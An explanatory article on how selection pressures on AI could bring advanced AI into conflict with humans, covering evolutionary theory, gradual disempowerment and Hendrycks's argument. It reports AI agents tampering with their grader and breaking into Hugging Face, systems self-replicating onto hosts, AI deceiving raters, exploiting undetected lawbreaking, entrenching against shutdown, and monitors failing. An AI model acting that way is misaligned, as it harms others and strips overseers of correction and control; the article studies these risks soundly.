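# Selection pressures and the emergence of conflict between advanced AI and humans

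## What do selection and conflict mean here?

Selection pressures on artificial intelligence (AI) are the conditions that make some AI systems spread more than others, such as what customers pay for, which tests developers run before a release, and how soon a rival firm will ship its own product. Biologists have long studied such pressures on living things. A smaller number of researchers now study whether similar pressures could bring advanced AI systems and humans into conflict, even if nobody sets out to build a hostile machine.

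In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. Butler proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants, and predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected them to treat humans kindly, as humans treat horses and dogs, because machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, but he still called for every machine to be destroyed.

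### Conflict of interest and conflict

Butler thought the interests of humans and machines were inseparable, yet he still wanted a war between them. He could hold both views because conflict is different from a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest exists when one party's gain is the other's loss, whether or not anyone acts on it. The buyer and seller of a used car have one, since any cut in the price benefits the buyer at the seller's expense, but they usually agree on a price. Conflict is action by one party against another that causes harm or loss, such as force, sabotage, coercion or seizure of resources. Two neighbours who disagree about a boundary are in conflict once one of them tears down the fence and the other hires a lawyer.

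Selection creates a conflict of interest when a trait that helps an AI system spread also harms people. Whether a fight follows depends on other things, such as whether the parties can strike a bargain and trust each other to keep it. Whether an individual AI system is benign, meaning that it doesn't optimise for anything bad for the people it affects, is a separate question.

Some researchers use "conflict" more broadly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, applies the word whenever parties with partly overlapping goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. This includes lawsuits and wars, but also overfishing that empties a fishery, even if the boats never attack each other. Under the narrower definition, the overfishing is only a conflict of interest that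 the fishermen handled badly.

The survey also distinguishes having the same goal from having a shared interest, which are easy to confuse when the parties are copies of one program. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have the same goal but opposed interests, while teammates who win or lose together have a shared interest. Most real interactions fall between these cases, and according to the survey, the same is likely to be true of AI agents that work faithfully for different users.

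### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard short account of natural selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who in *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. In the wording of his later writings, they are roughly these:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
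3. Differential reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

The 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) why this is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer brings any advantage.

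The listed conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". Scarcity isn't required either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can consume, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

AI systems meet all three conditions. The best data are on open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds) so that anyone can download and alter them. These models clearly vary. Hugging Face (2026), the main platform for sharing them, reports more than two million on its site, for purposes that range from writing code to controlling robots.

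Heredity comes mostly from copying and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, typically on a narrower task. The new model starts from its parent's parameters, so *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats a series of fine-tuned models as a family tree in which each model has one parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps trees of this kind across 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM language model and contains 147 models over five generations. Only two of the IBM model's eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own.

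Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs of models did. This is the right comparison because, in Godfrey-Smith's account, heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random. But the study compared the models' published descriptions, such as licence, language and task, so the result is indirect evidence about behaviour. Sibling models were also more alike than parent and child, which would not be expected from ordinary asexual reproduction. The reason is that developers change models quickly and tend to change them in the same direction. Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can work on such directed variation, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

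An AI system can also pass on more than its parameters to a successor. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, include prompts, stored memories, tools and code. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety writes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked last time. A lineage is a family of systems linked by copying, retraining or one system designing another.

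As for differential reproduction, adoption is extremely unequal. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are a crude measure of reproduction, since automated software inflates them and a download doesn't create a new model. Derivative models come closer to what Lewontin meant by offspring. By Hugging Face's count, which Constellation Research quoted, developers had built 151,448 derivatives on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, by the summer of 2026. That was 2.6 times the total for Meta. Alibaba put the number above 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The exact figure depends on what counts as a derivative, though the ranking is less sensitive to the definition. Rai also described how a leading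 family can extend its lead as more developers adopt it and build more versions, which attract new users.

All this meets Lewontin's conditions, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich stress in *The Selfish Machine* that these are a minimum and that real processes satisfy them to very different degrees. In AI, for instance, good ideas routinely pass between lineages, and engineers can often foresee what a change will do. Meeting the conditions is enough for selection to occur, but it doesn't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour AI systems that act against human interests therefore needs further premises.

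### A worked example

Imagine 10,000 copies of an AI assistant in use. Of these, 9,900 ask permission before spending a user's money, and the other 100 are a variant that spends it without asking. Some users find the variant more convenient, and in each generation it leaves 1.2 copies for every 1.0 that the ordinary assistant leaves.

After one generation there are 120 copies of the variant and still 9,900 of the ordinary kind. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, so after *t* generations it is

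(1/99) × 1.2^*t*

and the variant has a majority once this exceeds 1. Progress looks negligible at first. The variant's share is 5.9% after ten generations and 27.9% after twenty. It reaches 49.1% after 25 and 53.6% after 26, and by the fiftieth generation it stands at 98.9%.

Assistants became bolder on average, although no individual assistant changed its behaviour. There are still 9,900 cautious assistants in generation 50, but they are now a small part of a much larger population. The variant does not need to want to spread. The whole effect comes from users' preference for convenience, which is the selection pressure here, and from the variant's higher fitness (the number of copies it leaves).

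How long 26 generations take depends on what counts as a generation. They would take thirteen years if each generation were a new release every six months, but only 26 minutes if each were a new copy every minute. The number of generations depends on the size of the variant's advantage. At 1.02 copies instead of 1.2, the variant would need 233 generations to reach a majority.

The example also assumes that the advantage stays constant, but in reality it depends on the environment. Lewontin described an experiment in which biologists let RNA copy itself in a test tube. With a chemical inhibitor in the mixture, a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. If users of the imaginary assistant started getting unpleasant bills, the factor of 1.2 might shrink or reverse.

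### Four levels of selection

Rana and Singh list rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival and evasion as sources of selection pressure on AI. These sources belong to different levels, and the evidence is much better for some levels than for others.

Developers can observe selection most closely in training. They define a reward or a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to increase it. Behaviour that scores well persists and the rest fades. This is selection only in a loose sense, because a single system changes rather than the makeup of a population. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT model the two processes separately in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). In their Darwinian model, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and only the share of the population with each behaviour changes. In their Lamarckian model, individuals also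 learn and pass on what they have learned. Lo and Zhao prove that Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best variant starts out rare, and that inherited learning removes this dependence on the variant's starting share. In the example above, a variant that began as one copy in a million would need 76 generations to reach a majority. Developers train models and then copy the result, so AI combines both processes and can change faster than the example suggests.

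Developers choose which models to release and build on, and users choose which ones to adopt. The Hugging Face figures record millions of these choices. They clearly show that some lineages spread much more than others, but which traits made the difference is much less clear, because price, marketing and habit also affect what people download. Developers have started to automate their part of the selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that Lo and Zhao describe, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the changes that succeed.

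Firms and states are also subject to selection. A company that fields more effective AI may grow at its rivals' expense, and its AI systems spread along with it. Hendrycks gives corporations and militaries the main role in his account. The evidence for this kind of selection is mostly history and analogy. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to competitors, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so the winning design spread to the company it had beaten. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but browsers do not act on their own, so we can learn little from it about how rivalry would affect systems that do.

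Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus*. Selection among particles favours the mutant because it multiplies faster than the normal particle inside the cell, but selection among moulds removes it because a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Something similar could happen to an AI model that users love but that exposes its maker to ruinous lawsuits. So we can't safely infer what will eventually become common from selection at one level alone.

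The remaining possibility is that AI systems copy themselves and no one decides which copies survive. AI systems have copied themselves in tests, but no one has observed them evolving this way. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels cite cases in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into host computers and copied themselves there. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, likewise said that AI meeting every criterion for "genuine Darwinian evolution" is still to come, which implies a stricter standard than Lewontin's three conditions. Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how near that point is, but agrees that uncontrolled evolution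 of such systems would be a grave threat.

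## Is asking whether AI is benign the same as asking whether there will be conflict?

A developer can test a new model for signs that it is trying to harm people, but such tests can't show whether releasing it will lead to conflict, because that also depends on who else has AI, what those people want, and what each side could do to the other. The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because the most familiar bad scenario, a hostile machine attacking humanity, involves both a malign AI and a conflict.

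### What "benign" and "aligned" mean

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "malign" for an AI system that is "actively optimizing for something bad", and "benign" for one that isn't. Incompetence doesn't make a system malign, and Christiano accepted that a benign AI could still cause a catastrophe by mistake. A window, for example, is benign but won't protect anyone from a sight that drives them mad. Christiano treated how well a benign system would do in a conflict as a separate question, and hoped that one that was also powerful would do well.

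In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and many researchers have since adopted this definition. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also build an unaligned successor by accident. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano's stereotype of misalignment was an AI "working at cross purposes to humanity", for instance because it wants a future with a lot of paperclips.

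Aligned systems are usually benign, but not if the operator is a criminal. For example, an AI that helps a fraudster empty pensioners' bank accounts is aligned with the fraudster but malign towards the pensioners.

Calling an AI benign or malign describes what that one system is trying to do. Conflict is a relation between parties, and it depends on their power, their number, their incentives and the institutions around them. Benign parties can therefore still come into conflict, just as Europe could have gone to war in 1914 even if every general had been a decent man.

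*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes this distinction mathematically. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand a task to a machine (the agent), and the agents then interact. A failure of control occurs when an agent doesn't act in line with its own principal's preferences. A failure of cooperation occurs when the agents don't work well together. Either failure can come from the wrong aims or from too little ability, which gives four quantities to measure. Doing well on all four is enough to guarantee the best outcome for the principals, but doing well on only one is not.

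### Four combinations

Suppose two divorced parents each have an AI assistant, and the assistants have to divide up the school holidays. Both parents want the children at Christmas, so there is a conflict of interest, but the assistants propose alternate years and everyone accepts. This is the benign and peaceful case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the survey described earlier, notes that AI could help to settle disputes by searching more possible solutions, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. It also helps that the parents will have to deal with each other for years and that a court can enforce what they agree.

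Now suppose the parents are suing each other for sole custody and each tells the assistant to win. The assistants are still benign and as faithful as before, but they are now taking part in a conflict, digging up old messages and drafting accusations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the general point that aligning agents with different people won't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

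It is debatable whether an AI that harms others while serving its user is still benign. When an AI assistant helps a parent win custody, the other parent's loss is a consequence of reaching that goal. An AI that selects bombing targets for an army uses harm as the means to its goal, so on a strict reading it is not benign, however loyal it is to the army. The clearest examples of conflict involving benign systems are therefore lawsuits, sanctions and other contests in which nobody sets out to injure anyone.

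Faithful agents may fight because their principals want a fight. They could also start a fight that no principal wants, but only if they misjudge the situation and nobody checks with the principals in time. They might misjudge it because they are poor at bargaining or because they misread how much risk their principals would accept. Two trading agents that issued incompatible ultimatums within the same second would have both misjudged the situation and left no time to check.

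The survey also reports an experiment in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. This is weak evidence about faithful agents, since an agent that escalates when peace would be better for its country serves that country badly. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind current ones.

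Most people think first of non-benign systems in open conflict, and there is now a real, if limited, example. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a test of AI capabilities at OpenAI in 2026, in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Their behaviour is hard to call benign because they attacked someone else's computers as a means to an end, even though harming Hugging Face was apparently not their goal.

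The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes a far more extreme version, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith stresses that the systems needn't coordinate a takeover. They could have different goals, fight and trade with each other and with humans, and still end up with all the power.

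A system that isn't benign can still avoid conflict. For example, a trading program might defraud its customers if it could get away with it, but may never do so if it runs on rented computers, an exchange audits its trades and a regulator can freeze its accounts. Trade can have the same effect as deterrence and law. An AI that places no value on human welfare may still pay people for chips, electricity and repairs as long as it can't get them any other way. So bad aims aren't enough for a catastrophe. Power isn't enough either, since, as the philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, showing that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power doesn't yet show that humans would lose theirs.

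In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that how long peace between humans and an AI lasts depends on human leverage, which comes either from the AI's need for what humans supply or from the harm humans can do to it. Laws help only while someone can enforce them. If another AI enforces them, that AI's aims become the concern.

People can also fare badly without a conflict. In Mohseni's bargaining model, an agreement guarantees people only what they would have if talks broke down, which may be less than they had before AI. Mohseni compares this to the fate of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed, without any conflict with humans, once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

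### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system makes a coordinated attempt to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that these large systems serve people fairly well today because people influence them, not because the systems are benevolent. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer has a job too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Kulveit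 and colleagues think we underestimate the influence people have without trying because we have never seen a society without it.

Ordinary competition could lead firms to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to a rival that lets AI make faster and better decisions. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few similar costs or rules when they use AI. And once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

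Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on.

States could drift in the same way. They have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to build schools and tolerate some political rights. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Firms that gain from automation could also spend money to change laws and public opinion, so people couldn't count on politics to protect their economic position.

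The argument about culture is the most directly evolutionary. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This set a rough limit on how destructive a successful idea could be. If AI systems come to produce, pass on and consume much of our culture, an idea could thrive even while greatly harming humans.

Kulveit and colleagues offer an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

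This process can begin before full automation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams outcompete people because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less and less, important work will drift away from those values even while humans still do part of it.

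All of this is an argument about incentives. The figures on consumption and wages show how much the economy has relied on people, but they don't show that this reliance is ending. The critics mostly accept that the pressures exist but dispute what they will lead to.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asked when humans were ever in control. He saw no reason to think that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against people, since American and Chinese AI seem unlikely to collude much with each other. He expected lasting checks and balances instead, with many people owning cheap AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion, so that objection doesn't apply to their argument. Widespread ownership is a better objection, though competition among many owners may also increase the pressure on each of them to hand decisions over to AI.

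Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to answer. If AI does all the work, income that once went to wages will go to the owners of capital, who are human by default. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people at the top of the leading states and AI companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them beforehand. So he thinks the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. He guesses that a world in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either of these.

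Davidson adds that the slow pace would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI might be good if the AI is aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

Davidson seems right that falling wages don't by themselves transfer property to AI. But owning something on paper is different from controlling it. British tax officials still collect revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison is also awkward for Kulveit and colleagues, because English kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled from an invading army.

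Petr Jedlička (2026) presses this last point in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. In reality, he argues, people who saw themselves losing out would organise and resist. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. If so, there might well be conflict, but much of it would be between humans.

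Gradual disempowerment is not in itself conflict in the narrower sense. A firm that replaces its accountants, or outbids a town for electricity, isn't attacking anyone. The firm and the town have a conflict of interest over the electricity, which would become conflict if police cleared the town by force or the residents sabotaged the power lines. Under the survey's broader definition, the whole process could count as conflict if some other arrangement would have left people better off without making anyone worse off. The choice of definition matters in practice because measures that stopped every AI attack on humans could still do nothing about gradual disempowerment.

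### How selection connects the two questions

Selection can change the character of a population even if no system in it changes, as in the earlier example of assistants that spend money without asking.

Suppose a developer had tested one of the cautious assistants at the start and found it benign. That finding would still be correct fifty generations later, but it would describe very few of the assistants in use by then. To forecast conflict, the developer would also need to know which variants exist or are likely to appear, and what makes some of them spread.

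Mohseni works out when a misaligned minority would take over. In this model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share *x* of the resources, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *s* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

*s* × *q* < *x*

which means that the expected penalty is smaller than what an aligned variant gives up. If aligned variants leave people 20%, and monitors catch 80% of offenders and take half of what they have, the expected penalty is 40% and the misaligned variants die out.

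The result changes if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, so that detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common. There is then a tipping point at a misaligned share of

1 − *x* / (*s* × *q*)

where *q* is now the detection rate when misaligned variants are very rare. With the numbers above, the tipping point is 50%. Below it the misaligned variants disappear, and above it they take over. If the monitors catch only half of the offenders to begin with, the tipping point falls to 20%. Two populations of the same models, under the same rules, could therefore end up in opposite states because one started with more misaligned members.

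This is a theorem about a simple model, and it depends heavily on the assumption that variants spread faster when they keep more resources. Developers and customers can break that link by retiring variants they dislike, which Mohseni counts as a penalty. Lo and Zhao, using a different model, likewise find that alignment that depends on human control can erode once that control ends.

Selection can also favour conflict directly. If a developer trains several systems in a shared environment and keeps whichever gets the highest score, a system can win by raising its own score or by lowering the others'. The developer may never have wanted a system that sabotages others, and might find nothing wrong when testing the systems one at a time.

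### Would robustly benign AI solve the problem?

Some people would argue that this overcomplicates the matter, because no problem would remain if every AI system were robustly benign. This view has considerable merit. Many stories about disasters involving large numbers of AI systems include systems that fail their own users, which is ordinary misalignment. Selection also needs variation, so if no malign variants ever appeared, competition could not spread them.

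But "every" includes the systems of the most careless developer, altered copies of open-weight models, and successors that AI systems build themselves, including unaligned ones that an aligned AI might build by mistake. Mohseni argues that, where AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, a single insufficiently aligned system with resources is enough to push the human share down to the pre-AI baseline or below, even if another system is well aligned.

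A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes the same point using the example of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely plead their case, but other people in the city care only about their own growth and security, and the representatives can foresee what will happen. Carlsmith likewise allows that one developer could solve the alignment problem too late, because a rogue AI is already loose or the developer has too little power compared with more reckless rivals.

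"Robustly" has to mean over time and under competition. Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem is deliberately modest: someone has built superintelligent AI, can safely use its main abilities, and has so far avoided a loss of control. It doesn't require that the same developer could safely build even more powerful systems, keep pace with extremely incautious competitors, or stay safe for even the next few decades. Carlsmith defends this by arguing that safe superintelligent AI could then help with the harder goals. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a solution by his definition could leave the problem of the wider population of AI systems unsolved.

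It also matters whom the AI is benign towards. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* warns that an AI which obeys its user's intentions can help that user build a dangerous AI, and concludes that the safety of any technical advance depends on the human environment in which it is used. An AI that refused whenever its operator's plans would hurt someone else might count as benign, but it wouldn't always be trying to do what the operator wants, so it would fall short of alignment in Christiano's sense. An operator desperate to beat a rival would also have a reason to replace it with one that obeys.

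An AI that has no rivals and sincerely cares about people might still disempower them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI bound to protect human welfare could find it rational to manage the people who are able to overrule it, until their authority was only nominal. The paper compares this to Alexis de Tocqueville's picture of a mild, attentive government that keeps its citizens in "perpetual childhood". People would end up where gradual disempowerment would leave them, but without any competition driving the process. To rule this out, "benign" would have to include leaving people with a real ability to say no, as well as looking after them.

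So the claim is true if "every" and "robustly" cover all of this, but then it assumes somebody has already dealt with competition. From the start, Christiano wanted a general method for turning the products of any AI research programme into a benign system that could compete with what the programme would otherwise have built, ideally at an extra cost that grew more slowly than the programme itself. If that cost is small, developers gain little by skipping the method. If it is large, benign systems will lose ground to the alternatives unless customers, governments or other developers make up the difference.

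## Why might competition favour AI systems that act against human interests?

Christiano hoped to make benign AI cheap enough to compete. Hendrycks expects it to lose anyway. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures through which people would otherwise decide which systems spread.
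2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish traits. It can also produce altruism, but only under conditions that AI development doesn't meet.
3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks accepts that some developers may build altruistic AI, but he thinks others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it.

The first premise is qualified by "may", so the conclusion can't be much firmer without evidence of how strong selection will be. Hendrycks accepts that this is a question of degree. He expects strong selection if AI systems adapt quickly, there are many different ones, and firms or countries compete hard.

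Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense that doesn't require ill will. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, reaches its next host by making an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it. This behaviour spread because flukes that did it left more offspring. In the same sense, Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a clerk's work and leaves the clerk jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. He also counts AI systems as selfish if they help each other but not people.

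This definition makes the second premise easier to accept, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds, because a world full of selfish AI could just be a world with a lot of automation. For a catastrophe to follow, selection would also have to favour traits such as deception and the pursuit of power, and Hendrycks describes a series of steps by which it might.

### From delegation to loss of control

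The process starts with delegation. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then manage the inbox, then spend money from the company's bank account. After months without a mistake, the executive checks its work less and gives it vaguer jobs, such as planning a marketing campaign. Companies that restrict their AI more tightly fall behind, and eventually the executive is in charge only in name.

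This is the most believable part of the story, though months without a mistake are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions without an error, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. An AI with an error rate just under that limit would make nearly 3,000 mistakes in its next million decisions. A cautious firm would want to test for longer, but its competitors may not wait.

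In a military example from Hendrycks, commanders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse and the enemy doesn't. Some would take the risk, and this may even be rational for them if they think defeat would be as bad as extinction, but people in neutral countries would share the risk and gain nothing.

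Hendrycks argues that competition also favours AI systems with weaker constraints. In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI will generally do better, on his account, because it can break the law whenever doing so is advantageous, even if it rarely does.

Suppose a purchasing agent has twenty deals in which a bribe would bring in an extra $50,000, and the fine for bribery is $400,000. In ten of the deals, the chance of getting caught is 5%, so a bribe gains $30,000 on average. In the other ten, the chance is 20%, so a bribe loses $30,000 on average. An agent that can tell them apart will bribe only in the first ten and expect to make $300,000 more than an honest agent. An agent that can't tell them apart, and bribes in all twenty, will gain nothing on average. So weaker constraints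 are an advantage only for an AI that is good at judging when it will get caught, which suggests that this step becomes more important as AI becomes more capable.

The example also assumes that everyone treats the two agents alike. Suppliers might prefer an agent that they know can't cheat them, and the owner of an agent that is willing to deceive regulators has reason to worry that it may also be willing to deceive its owner.

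Tyler Cowen raised a similar doubt in his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked whether people really want ruthless assistants and said that he didn't. His main complaint was that Hendrycks had offered a series of verbal arguments where evolutionary biologists and economists would use a formal model. He considered this a weak basis for the probability of doom, above 80%, that he attributed to Hendrycks.

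Cowen wanted any such model to include two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, so AI will evolve to please people. The second is that people can use contracts that reward an AI for its results. In standard economic theory, if an agent cares only about its average payoff, its employer can get the best possible outcome by charging it a fixed fee and letting it keep everything the project earns. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat under the best available contract. If it shirked completely, people would stop investing in it, and selection would remove it.

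Cowen was right to ask for a model, and researchers have since built several. But his two assumptions are less reassuring than he suggested. The contract works for an agent that values the payment and can cover its losses. An AI that owns nothing can't compensate anyone for a disaster, so it may gain from gambles that its employer would strongly oppose. Even a perfect contract protects only the employer, not other people the AI harms.

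Hendrycks argues that people can select AI systems only on what they see, which is often whether a system gets results but not how. They will therefore copy the most effective systems, including those that use harmful or illegal methods undetected. An AI can also spread by only appearing useful. If it knows more than the people who rate its answers, they will reward it for telling them what they already believe. Hendrycks's example from existing technology is the recommendation algorithm. Platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention and drop the rest, so the most addictive ones survive. These algorithms do please people in Cowen's sense, at least in the short term.

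Hendrycks argues that a company is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one deeply embedded in its daily work, so the embedded kind becomes more common over time. If AI became this embedded in power grids or the financial system, switching it off might cause more disruption than anyone was willing to accept.

His browser example suggests that such positions can be less secure than they look. Internet Explorer lost its users even though Microsoft had prevented them from removing it and some websites wouldn't work without it. But those users had better browsers to switch to, and Internet Explorer, unlike an AI system, couldn't argue against its own removal. A company whose AI systems all came from the same lineage might have no alternative.

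In the last step, humans lose influence over the next generation of AI. Once AI systems run AI research, they could modify their designs hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Hendrycks expects the least constrained systems to improve fastest and drift furthest from what their original programmers intended.

Even small errors could cause such drift. If each redesign had a 99.9% chance of preserving some safety property, and nobody repaired the property once it was lost, the chance that it survived 1,000 redesigns would be only 37%. A faithful AI with good tests could notice the loss and restore the property, so the outcome depends on whether checking keeps pace with redesign.

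Hendrycks argues from history that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, and its reasoning was harder to inspect. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers hadn't anticipated. This history shows developers giving up transparency for better performance, but it doesn't show them or their customers choosing systems that harm people. Deep Blue was also safe mainly because it could only play chess.

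### Why altruism might not evolve

Hendrycks reviews the main ways in which altruism and cooperation arise, and argues that none of them would reliably protect humans. He considers them because natural selection has produced altruistic behaviour in animals, so it might also produce AI that is kind to people. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony.

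In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another that is likely to return the favour. In indirect reciprocity, an individual that helps others gains a reputation for being helpful, and third parties treat it better. Hendrycks thinks both would lead AIs to cooperate with people only for as long as people have something to offer. Humans cooperate a great deal with each other but very little with ravens, which have little to give us.

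This seems right for direct reciprocity, though it leaves open how long AI will need people. It is less obvious for reputation. An AI that cheats humans shows every other AI how it treats those who can't retaliate, and any of them might one day be just as vulnerable. But they might not see humans as comparable to themselves, and so might not take the cheating as a warning, much as few people refuse to do business with someone who eats pork.

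Kin selection favours help for relatives, since they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition for it in 1964:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is how closely they are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favours a sacrifice if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, requiring the cost-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. *r* is roughly zero between a human and an AI, so almost no sacrifice would qualify. It is 1 between exact copies of an AI, so selection would favour any help whose benefit exceeds its cost. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems favour each other. Hendrycks points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and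 that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

Hamilton's rule applies when helping a relative leads to more copies of the helper's traits. Today, developers mostly decide how many copies of a model to run, based on how well it serves customers. Copies that secretly helped each other at the customers' expense would spread only if nobody noticed. Nepotism therefore becomes a concern only if people first lose sight of what AI is doing or lose the power to choose which models to run.

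Group selection could favour altruism if groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. Hendrycks replies that a mixed group of humans and AI will beat an AI-only group if the humans contribute something, but not otherwise. He adds that competition between groups tends to make their members crueller to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

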